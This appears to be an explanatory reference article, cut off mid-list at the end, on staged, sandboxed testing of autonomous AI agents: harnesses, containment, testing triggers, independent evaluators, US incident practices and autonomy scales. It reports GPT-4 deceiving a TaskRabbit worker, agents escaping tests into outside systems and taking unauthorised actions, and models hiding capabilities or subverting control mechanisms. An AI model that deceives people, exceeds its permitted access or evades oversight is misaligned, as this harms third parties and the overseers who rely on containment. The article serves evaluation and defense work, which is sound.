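# Staged, sandboxed evaluation of AI systems that develop autonomous capabilities

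## What staged, sandboxed evaluation is

Staged, sandboxed evaluation is a method for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can act on their own. Testers put the system in a closed computing environment, give it tasks and record what it does. If the results meet conditions written beforehand, the testers give the system somewhat more access to real data, services or people and continue testing. The method matters most for systems that can plan, use software tools and work for hours without help, because they can do a lot before anyone checks on them.

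### The parts of a test

A *model* is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. Here it is usually a large language model, which by itself only takes in text and produces more text. A *tool* is software that the model can call on, such as a web search, a command line or an email program. An *agent* is a model connected to tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model proposes the next action. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or the testers' limit on steps.

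Turning a model into an agent takes very little software. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with GPT-4 in March 2023, describes how outside testers from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used a simple loop that let the model execute code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. They then examined whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more and set up further copies.

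The *harness* is the software around the model. It gives the agent its tasks, runs its tool calls and keeps the record. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. The harness determines which tools the model has and what it sees after an error, so a test result reflects both the model and the harness. ARC's evaluation team concluded in *ARC Evals new report* (2023) that the quality of the prompts and the "scaffolding", an older word for roughly the same thing as the harness, appeared to significantly affect what its agents could do. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do the task. In Asterisk's interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, the interviewee says most of the work is elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do.

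A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The word has other uses, and Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, complain that reviewers can tell little from the name alone, since researchers apply it to simulators and supervised field trials as well. Their own definition requires explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and the capture of evidence. They write a sandbox as a list of eight components:

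S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

Their worked example is a warehouse robot. For an agent that writes code, U would be the agent under test, E an imitation of a company's servers, B the boundary around them, and C whatever the testers can vary, such as the task or a planted fault. M would be the monitoring, I the means of intervening, such as a switch that ends the run, and A the logs and version records kept for review. R is the residual risk, the harm that could cross the boundary despite the controls. Because the definition includes R, testers must write that risk down. Including R also distinguishes a sandbox from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which allows comparison between systems and can be run without considering containment.

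Around the sandbox there should be an *outer boundary*: controls that stay in force even when testers relax safeguards inside.

A *capability test* measures what a system can do when it tries, while a *propensity test* measures what it chooses to do when several courses of action are open to it. To test capability, testers give the agent clear instructions and good tools and let it try again. When testing propensity, they can't tell the agent to misbehave, because the result would no longer show what it chooses on its own. They might instead set an ordinary task, leave a forbidden shortcut within reach, and count how often the agent takes it.

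An episode from the GPT-4 test shows how easily capability and propensity can be confused. The model had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal this and should invent an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. This is fairly clear evidence that the model could get a person's help by deceiving them, but weak evidence of its propensity to do so. OpenAI presents a single illustrative exchange from a test of whether the model could gather resources, and does not report how often the model would have told the truth.

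*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also distort both kinds of test. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) notes that a capable agent may then change its behaviour or hide what it can do.

*Deployment* means putting a system to real use. *Public deployment* makes it available to customers or to anyone. *Internal deployment* is use inside the company that built the model, before or without public release. A company's staff may let an unreleased model work on source code and live servers long before a customer sees it, so a test just before the public launch comes too late to cover that internal use.

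### Why a test can do harm

An agent with no network access, no tools and only five minutes to work will probably harm nobody, but its testers will learn almost nothing about how it would behave with network access, tools and a week. Testers need to give the agent more freedom to see what it can do, and that freedom can lead to harm outside the test. Lu points out that this includes harm to organisations that don't train, evaluate or host the model.

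One might expect ordinary software testing to have solved this already. In an ordinary test, engineers run a program against a test case, and if the program fails, it fails; a developer changes the code and runs another round. An agent can go through that cycle by itself within a single run. When its first approach fails it can plan again, try another tool, search somewhere else, delegate part of the work, or write new code for a second attempt. The harness often encourages this, because it states the outcome to reach and leaves the method open. Lu therefore describes the evaluation of agents as an active process of optimisation, where the older picture was passive measurement of a fixed object. (In a typical run the trained model itself stays the same. It is the plan that changes.)

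Suppose testers ask an agent to recover a file from an imitation server, but they forgot to put the file there. A conventional program would return an error. The agent still has a goal and time left, so it keeps looking, and a connection to another service or to the real internet is now useful to it. A goal, persistence and a gap in the boundary are enough for this to happen, even if the agent has no malice or tendency to break rules. A simulated environment therefore offers no protection by itself if there is a way out of it.

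Lu argues from the design of such systems and reports no experiment, so her article does not show how often agents search in this way. Her argument is weaker for short tasks with one obvious route, but it seems hard to dispute for the long, open-ended tasks on which testers most want evidence. She concludes that the practical problem is where to interrupt, constrain or observe the loop without destroying the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

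Her answer starts from a comparison of evaluation and deployment, on the ground that controls designed for deployment may not suit a test.

| Dimension | During evaluation | During deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability uncertainty | Testers investigate abilities and failures that the controls may never have met. | Controls fit abilities that testers have already assessed. A change to the model, tools or environment calls for reassessment. |
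| Control configuration | Testers may relax chosen safeguards to see behaviour that these would suppress. | Safeguards stay on and hold the system to permitted actions and access. |
| Control placement | Protective controls sit outside the boundary under test, so relaxing an inner safeguard leaves the real world protected. | Controls operate throughout the system and stop unsafe or unauthorised actions before they do harm. |
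| Observation | High-risk runs may justify fuller records, closer review and a lower threshold for flagging anomalies. | Monitoring has to work at scale, with a manageable load of reviews and false alarms. |
| Intervention | Testers may let an expected failure continue inside safe containment to see what follows. They stop if containment is under threat or the run reaches an agreed limit. | Operators block or contain unsafe activity, and escalate, suspend or shut down according to its severity and urgency. |

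Which controls testers leave on and where they place them depend on each other. For example, testers may switch off a filter that normally stops the agent from scanning a network, to find out whether it would scan. This is reasonable only if a separate control, out of the agent's reach, keeps any scan inside the test network. For this reason, the sandbox sits inside an outer boundary.

Evaluation differs most from normal security practice in when to intervene. A security team that finds an intruder will usually want to cut the connection, but a tester may have a reason to wait, because the test may be designed to observe what the agent does after getting out of an inner sandbox, such as looking for another route or recruiting another agent. Waiting is defensible only if the outer boundary holds. This is how testers should arrange evaluations, but they have not always done so. Lu lists misconfigured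 network boundaries and inadequate monitoring among the failures in the evaluation incidents of 2026.

The two columns are best read as the ends of a scale. A trial with a few real users, for example, is partly a test and partly a deployment. As a system moves towards wider use, testers can no longer relax safeguards to see what happens, because real people are using it.

### Early history

Computer scientists studied how to contain programs long before AI agents existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it leaked nothing to its owner. Total isolation, in which the program may call no other program, would prevent leaks, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. Even routine use of the operating system can leak information, because a program can vary how much it computes, reads or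 writes, and a second program can recover a message from the changes in the machine's performance. Lampson called paths that were never intended for communication *covert channels*, and he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where closing them was too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much could leak. He also accepted that some programs would not work under confinement, a problem that testers of AI agents also face. His concern was leaked information, but an agent can also act on other systems. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, considered how to contain a hypothetical AI more capable than people. They analysed an "Oracle AI", which, unlike a tool-using agent, acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still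 be potentially dangerous.

The idea of stages has a separate origin, in decisions about publishing models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but withheld it for fear of misuse and released a much smaller version instead. In a May update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI adopted "staged release", the gradual release of a family of models so that people could assess the effects after each step. It released four sizes over nine months, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). Evidence from one size informed the decision about the next. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10, and the last three sizes scored 6.07, 6.72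 and 6.91. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI gave the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Each stage released a larger model, which anyone could download and keep. In staged evaluation, the model can stay the same while its permissions, surroundings and supervision change, and the developer can take access back as long as it keeps control of the model. Stability AI lost that control over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, when the weights (the file of trained parameters) leaked 12 days after the company first offered it as a hosted service (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

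Before GPT-4's release, ARC tested earlier versions of it for autonomous capabilities. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server and hiding traces on the current one. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks), and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that reliably judging the launched model would require testing the final version with fine-tuning. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to novel challenges. ARC's evaluation team has since become the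 organisation METR, which on 22 September 2026 published a summary of its independent pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### The procedure

A *stage* is a period in which a system's permissions, surroundings and supervision stay fixed. A *gate* is the set of written conditions the system must meet to pass to the next stage. A *stopping condition* is an event or measurement, specified before a run, that ends the run. The procedure has eight steps, of which monitoring and stopping apply from the first run onwards.

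1. Decide whether the system needs this kind of test, at what point in its development, and who should run it.
2. Define independence: state which kinds of human help count as input and which do not.
3. Measure how long and how difficult a task the system can complete under that definition.
4. Contain the system in a sandbox with an outer boundary, and check both before the agent starts.
5. Test conduct, meaning whether the agent keeps to its task and its limits when it could do otherwise.
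6. Stage the widening of access, and fix in advance how much evidence each gate demands.
7. Monitor the runs through records that the agent cannot alter.
8. Stop when a stopping condition occurs, find out what happened, and resume only from a configuration that someone has checked.

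## Deciding which systems to test, when, and who tests them

An agent that can write and run code for a day probably needs to be tested on a sealed network with people watching it, while one that can only look things up in a fixed set of documents hardly needs these precautions. Developers have to decide what to do for the systems in between, and they have to keep revisiting that decision because a test result describes one version of a system with one set of tools, and both change often.

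### What should trigger a test

Each event in the table is a reason to test a system, or to test it again.

| Trigger | Why an earlier result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The system reaches a capability threshold, or testers cannot rule out that it has | The developer chose the existing controls for a weaker system. | The containment, then the capability in question and what the agent does with it |
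| Training produces a new checkpoint | The model itself differs and may have gained skills or habits. | A small fixed set of tasks, and the full set if the scores move |
| The agent gets new tools or permissions | The same model can now do more, and to more people. | Tasks that need the new tool, including some where it offers a forbidden shortcut |
| The agent gets a memory that lasts between sessions | An event in one session can influence a later one. | Sequences of sessions as well as single runs |
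| The agent changes its own memory, skills or rules | Users are no longer dealing with the system that testers examined. | The changed version, and what the agent later does with the change |

The words "cannot rule out" in the first row matter because a developer who waits for proof that a system has crossed a threshold may deploy a dangerous system on the basis of a poor test. Acting on doubt will lead to some unnecessary tests, but that seems the less serious mistake.

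A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at some point in training. Until recently, external evaluators often received only the final one, shortly before public release. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues against this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such a test comes too late for internal deployment, and it covers only the model. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where its staff use it. Apollo's main example comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do the earlier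 testing itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Fully testing every checkpoint would be slow and expensive, so the table starts with a small set of tasks. In guidance published in October 2026, US agencies ask for a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment begins, but the National Law Review reports that one assessment can cover several runs, which could also save time and money. Training runs are included because agents also act during training, sometimes with tools and a network connection.

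### Agents that change themselves

Ordinary use of a language model leaves its parameters as they were. For such a model, a test before release can at least claim to have examined the thing that people will use. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey the systems for which this no longer holds. They call an agent *self-evolving* when its own observations, actions or feedback update something that it keeps and that changes what it does later. They write the agent at step t as four parts:

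A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

Θ stands for the model's parameters, M for its memory, T for its tools and saved skills, and W for its workflow, the rules for ordering work and passing it to other agents. An agent can change a great deal through M, T and W without changing Θ.

The agent changes in a loop. It attempts a task, which produces a trace and some feedback. An update mechanism uses these to propose a set of possible changes. A selection rule then picks one or none of them, based on how useful each is estimated to be and whether it is authorised. When the agent adopts a change, A_t becomes A_{t+1}. A test before release examines A_0, but after fifty tasks users may be working with A_50, which no tester has seen.

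An agent can become unsafe even if every update passes the authorisation check, because the check covers only the requirements that somebody thought to include, and the estimate of usefulness does not measure safety. Suppose a coding agent finds, on a test server, that skipping a confirmation step saves time, and writes itself a note. Some tasks later, it turns the note into a general rule and follows it on a live server, where the confirmation step protected customers' data. Nobody attacked the agent, and a tester who read the original note would have found it true and harmless. Chen and colleagues describe how legitimate information becomes unsafe when the agent gives it more persistence, authority or scope than it had when it was valid. They therefore separate permission to store information from *activation authority*, which is permission for that information to influence a later action.

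How often this happens is much less clear. The survey draws on 683 papers and contributes a way of analysing them. It cites work in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe, both on the web and when acting through a physical or simulated body. But Chen and colleagues found little research on whether a repair still holds once the agent starts adapting again. There is therefore a strong argument for retesting, but little evidence for any particular interval between tests.

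Testers can avoid some of this by tying the retest to an event. They can freeze M, T and W during a stage and let the agent adopt its accumulated changes only at the end, after the whole batch has been tested. They can also save a copy of all four parts with each result, so that anyone can later tell which version was tested. Chen and colleagues want one check when the agent adopts a change and another when it reuses the changed state, because a note may have no effect until a situation leads the agent to retrieve it. Their definition excludes systems that only retrieve text from a fixed collection, and the other triggers are enough for those.

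### Company thresholds and who judges them

The large developers have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. The table paraphrases those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Companies revise these documents, sometimes heavily, so a tester should use the version in force on the day of the test.

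| | AI research | Cyber capability | Autonomy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *High*: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical*: fully automated AI research. | *High*: removes bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target. *Critical*: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. | A subject for research, with no threshold | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group |
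| Anthropic | Lower level: fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: dramatically speeds up the growth of AI capability. | A subject for investigation, with no formal threshold | Covered by the research thresholds | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale. | Exploratory: reasons well enough about its own aims and situation that it might undermine human control | Internal governance councils |

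The research thresholds are the easiest to picture because each compares the system with people in a known job. But "strong", "dramatically" and "severe" leave a lot to judgement, and at all three companies the developer's own staff make that judgement. If they find that a model has crossed a threshold, the company faces extra safeguards, delay and cost. An outsider without access to the model cannot easily tell whether the company's interest in avoiding these has affected the finding.

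### What is required and what is voluntary

Few laws require AI developers to accept outside checks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to carry out its own evaluations. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers starting in 2028.

The federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary. In June 2026 the president ordered a scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before release if the developer agrees, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recounts in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'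 Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The signatories agree to four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that watch a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

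The accord appoints no shared auditor and prescribes no shared testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Two signatories could therefore both meet their commitments with audits that have almost nothing in common.

The accord's title reflects a change of vocabulary. On the day of the signing, the president issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers exactly the systems that the legal definition of AI already covered. Mondaq's legal summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, explains that this definition includes any machine-based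 system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, and that existing statutes and contracts keep the old term. "SI agent" in a US government document since October 2026 therefore does not imply a system far more capable than any person, which is what "superintelligence" usually means elsewhere.

### Who can run the tests

The developer has the best access because its staff can inspect the parameters, the training record and the logs, and can test a checkpoint on the day it appears. This makes the developer's own tests indispensable when speed matters. But the staff work for the company that wants to sell the model, so outsiders have good reason to discount a reassuring result that nobody else has checked.

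Developers also hire contractors, who bring specialist skill and often their own test environment. The two become dependent on each other, because the developer pays the contractor's fee and relies on its environment. Irregular, a firm that runs cyber evaluations, built a test scenario that was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. Various customers disclosed incidents that Irregular later traced to the same fault in that scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a testing contract should let the buyer find out, months later, whether a given run used a configuration that turned out to be faulty.

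Government testers have no commercial stake in the result. In the United States, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests models. In May 2026, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that these allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that the centre lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also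 tests models before release and relies on companies for access.

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are the remaining outside option. Most are small nonprofits. They have reputations to protect, and some fund their own work, but they usually see only what the developer lets them see. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome report may worry that it won't be invited back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that the problem is, as always, money, and that somebody has to work out who pays.

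### Whether the promised embedding has happened

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company for months and follows a model through training, testing and internal use. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to host such evaluators and give them employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. By late November both companies had signed up outsiders. Anthropic had given a small team employee-level access, while OpenAI had granted narrower access.

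The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture was an odd choice for a test of independence, because Anthropic pays it directly and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic concedes that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

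In October Anthropic gave employee-level access to six people from METR. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security vendors, which were mostly warm, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs dissented. He expected the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the risk reviews, incident reports and test results that reach any employee. He compared the outcome to two people auditing a large network, who find real faults but only where they have time to look. Krell has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but his argument about workload is persuasive. Such a team can show that a problem exists, but if it reports nothing about some part of the company, that means very little unless it also reports which parts it examined.

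In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo, METR and the research company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards this behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning could detect it.

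Apollo describes its access as "scoped", so the team will work within agreed limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He finds it plausible that the agreements fulfill the White House accord, as OpenAI says, but notes that OpenAI doesn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The announcement supports his conclusion about access, at least for Apollo. However, OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because readers can then judge how much a clean report covers.

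Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three ways embedding could fail: too little access, too few resources, or findings that have no influence on the company's decisions. The agreements so far deal mostly with access. Someone judging an embedded evaluation should also ask how many people took part, who paid them, what else they sell to the company, what they were unable to check, and whether anyone at the company had to respond to their findings before going ahead.

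### The US key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten "key practices" for incidents that arise while developers train or evaluate agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. NIST's testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, drew on its experience of running secure tests, and members of a NIST consortium commented on the text, according to Executive Gov. The practices are part of a larger plan, and NIST also intends to revise its general guide to incident response to cover AI, though MeriTalk found no deadlines in the plan.

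The practices are voluntary, and the agencies state that they are not legal or compliance guidance. The lawyers who summarised them for the National Law Review nonetheless expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and expect the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires, so a developer that ignores the practices is taking a risk. The practices are intended for organisations that train or evaluate capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA singles out unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. The agencies recommend that developers work with independent external auditors and evaluators, and that they start or resume a run only if senior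 leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

Three definitions hold the document together:

- A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or keeps it under human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit.
- A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.
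- An action is *uninstructed* if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an information system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The harm need not involve hacking. An agent can cause a control incident by making an unauthorised payment or writing to an outsider without permission. Because the definition includes implicit policies, the payment can count even if no written rule forbade it.

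Whether an action counts as a control incident depends mainly on whether it was "uninstructed". If an agent on a research task scans a neighbouring company's network because its own data source has failed, that is a control incident, since nobody told it to do so. If a firewall stops the scan, it is probably a near-miss. If the agent scans the network because hidden text on a web page ordered it to (a *prompt injection* attack), the agencies count the action as instructed. It may still be a cybersecurity incident, and the harm to the neighbouring company is the same. The distinction helps investigators, who need to know whether the agent departed from its task by itself or followed somebody else's orders. Separating the two may be difficult in practice, since an agent's reasons for an action can mix what it read with what it worked out.

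TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the exclusion of prompt injection, among other things. It argues that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and overlooked the organisations affected by agents. By the article's count, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. The article also objects that the layers developers are told to monitor (model, harness, host and network) leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on somebody else's system.

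The author is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, and several of the article's ten recommendations call for monitoring of the kind such companies sell. The point about audience still holds, because a hospital or a small software company would find little in the practices about what to do when a stranger's agent appears in its systems.

The agencies do ask developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those who have to respond. The article mentions the request to notify and advises companies to make themselves easy to find and to write notice terms into their contracts with agent vendors. Slow notification is the larger worry. OpenAI told Australia of one breach after 84 days, according to the article, and many organisations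 keep their logs for only 90 days.

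## What counts as independence from human input

When a test report states that an agent completed a task autonomously, readers who rely on that statement need to know what the people around the agent did, because a system can be autonomous in one sense while depending heavily on people in another.

### What "autonomous" can mean

Autonomy can refer to what a system is permitted to do without human input or to what it is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the first meaning, defining autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A developer can therefore give a very capable agent low autonomy by making it ask before every action. The paper also gives an example of a weak agent with high autonomy, which has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised. *INSYTE*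 (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for classifying AI systems, uses the second meaning, defining autonomy as a system's capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control.

An agent that asks for approval 20 times during a run may need the answers, or its developer may require it to ask, in which case it might do equally well alone. To find out what the agent would do without the approval step, testers have to remove that step inside the sandbox and run the task again.

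Independence also depends on who chooses the goal, who chooses the method and who carries out the steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A test task normally supplies the goal too, so passing it is not evidence that the agent could find a worthwhile goal for itself.

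The time between human contacts is a better measure of independence than total running time. An agent that runs for thirty hours but receives an instruction every hour has never worked alone for more than an hour.

Finally, an agent that needs no help may still be unable to rewrite its own memory and tools, or to obtain money, accounts and computing power beyond what its developer gave it. These abilities affect how long the agent could continue after its operator stopped supporting it, which is why ARC tested GPT-4 for them.

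### Human help that is easy to miss

Most people would count a message sent during the run as human input. Much of the help comes before the run or after it.

A detailed prompt can contain most of the solution. An agent told "The booking page is slow; fix it" has to find the cause, while an agent told "The booking page is slow because it queries the database once per customer; combine the queries" only has to implement the fix. In Anthropic's coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the person had more expertise in the subject. One instruction from an expert may therefore produce a long unaided run when one from a novice would not, and a tester who only counts instructions will attribute the difference to the agent.

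The harness can contain help too. Testers often improve it after watching an agent fail, for example by adding a command that prepares the database or a reminder to run the tests. These changes are reasonable in a capability test, but if testers wrote them for this task, the agent didn't solve that part of it.

Even a short hint can be decisive. An agent may spend hours on the wrong explanation for a fault until someone writes "look at the time zones", which ends the search. A hint's length and the time it took to write are therefore poor measures of how much work it saved.

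A person who picks the best of several attempts also contributes more than it seems. If an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A person who can recognise the successful attempt thus raises the success rate from 30% to 83%. The agent did all the work in the chosen attempt, but it could not have picked that attempt itself.

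Checking the agent's answer has a similar effect if the agent may try again, because each rejection gives it information. An agent that has narrowed a fault down to four possible causes can identify the right one after at most three rejections. A check that allows no further attempt gives the agent no usable information and is part of scoring.

A report can disclose all this briefly. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the author forecasts when AI will be able to do several of his own work tasks. He explains in a note beside the forecasts that the AI works alone on every task except one, where it receives two rounds of comments, and that a result counts only if he would want to use it in practice.

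Evaluators need to record help from other AI systems separately from human input. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the request, human or AI. By that definition, an agent that waits for another model's approval has a user, even if no person has looked at its work for days.

### The main schemes

Engineers have ranked machines by their independence since the first "levels of automation" for factories in the 1950s. Most of these rankings use a single scale that runs from full human control to no human involvement.

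ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework produced for NIST in 2005, has separate axes for mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from a human operator. A robot that crosses an empty car park unaided rates the same on independence as one that crosses a battlefield unaided, but lower on environmental complexity.

Feng and colleagues return to a single scale, with levels defined by the user's role. To place an agent on it, they propose *assisted evaluation*. Testers set a pass mark T and first run the tasks with no user. An agent that reaches T is at level 5. If it falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, then gives advice in later rounds, and so on until the agent reaches T. The least user involvement the agent needs to reach T determines its level. To save money, testers can start at the level they expect and move up or down.

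The definition bases autonomy on what the designers intend, but this procedure measures the least help an agent needs, which is closer to an ability. An agent can fail the first round because it lacks the skill or because its designers made it wait for an approval that never came, so the log has to record which of these happened.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides another scale. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks American jobs into tasks. It lists more than sixty AI research tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one.

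| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Epoch AI: the AI's part in a task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No such level | *Not used*: adds nothing |
| 1 | *Operator*: plans and decides, and calls on the agent for help | *Marginal*: occasionally convenient, without changing who does the work |
| 2 | *Collaborator*: shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time | *Assists*: speeds up parts; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
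| 3 | *Consultant*: gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and works for long periods | *Collaborates*: does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | *Approver*: steps in only for obstacles, passwords and consequential actions | *Leads*: completes most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | *Observer*: reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch | *Autonomous*: works end to end with little or no human involvement |

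In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's ladder. When the company reported that Claude "leads" about a quarter of this work, it meant level 4, so a human may have corrected and approved every piece of it. Anthropic's level 5 differs slightly from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's wording covers only how a task gets done, but in Anthropic's version, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it, the system would also identify the problem and determine what work it requires.

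The ratings depend on what people wrote down. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the tasks were done, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. A correction that an engineer gave aloud would not appear in these records, so the method may overstate independence. Unlike Anthropic's ratings, Epoch AI's came from people outside the companies whose work they rated, but Epoch AI still calls them "quite subjective".

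Porter and colleagues go furthest from the single ladder. INSYTE has eight axes, each running from 0 to 5:

- *underspecification*, how little the designers spelled out the steps from input to output;
- *adaptiveness* to uncertainty and change;
- *breadth*, the range of task types;
- *depth*, the number and complexity of steps in a task;
- *environmental diversity*, the variety of things in the surroundings and of their interactions;
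- *environmental dynamism*, how often, how fast and how much the surroundings change;
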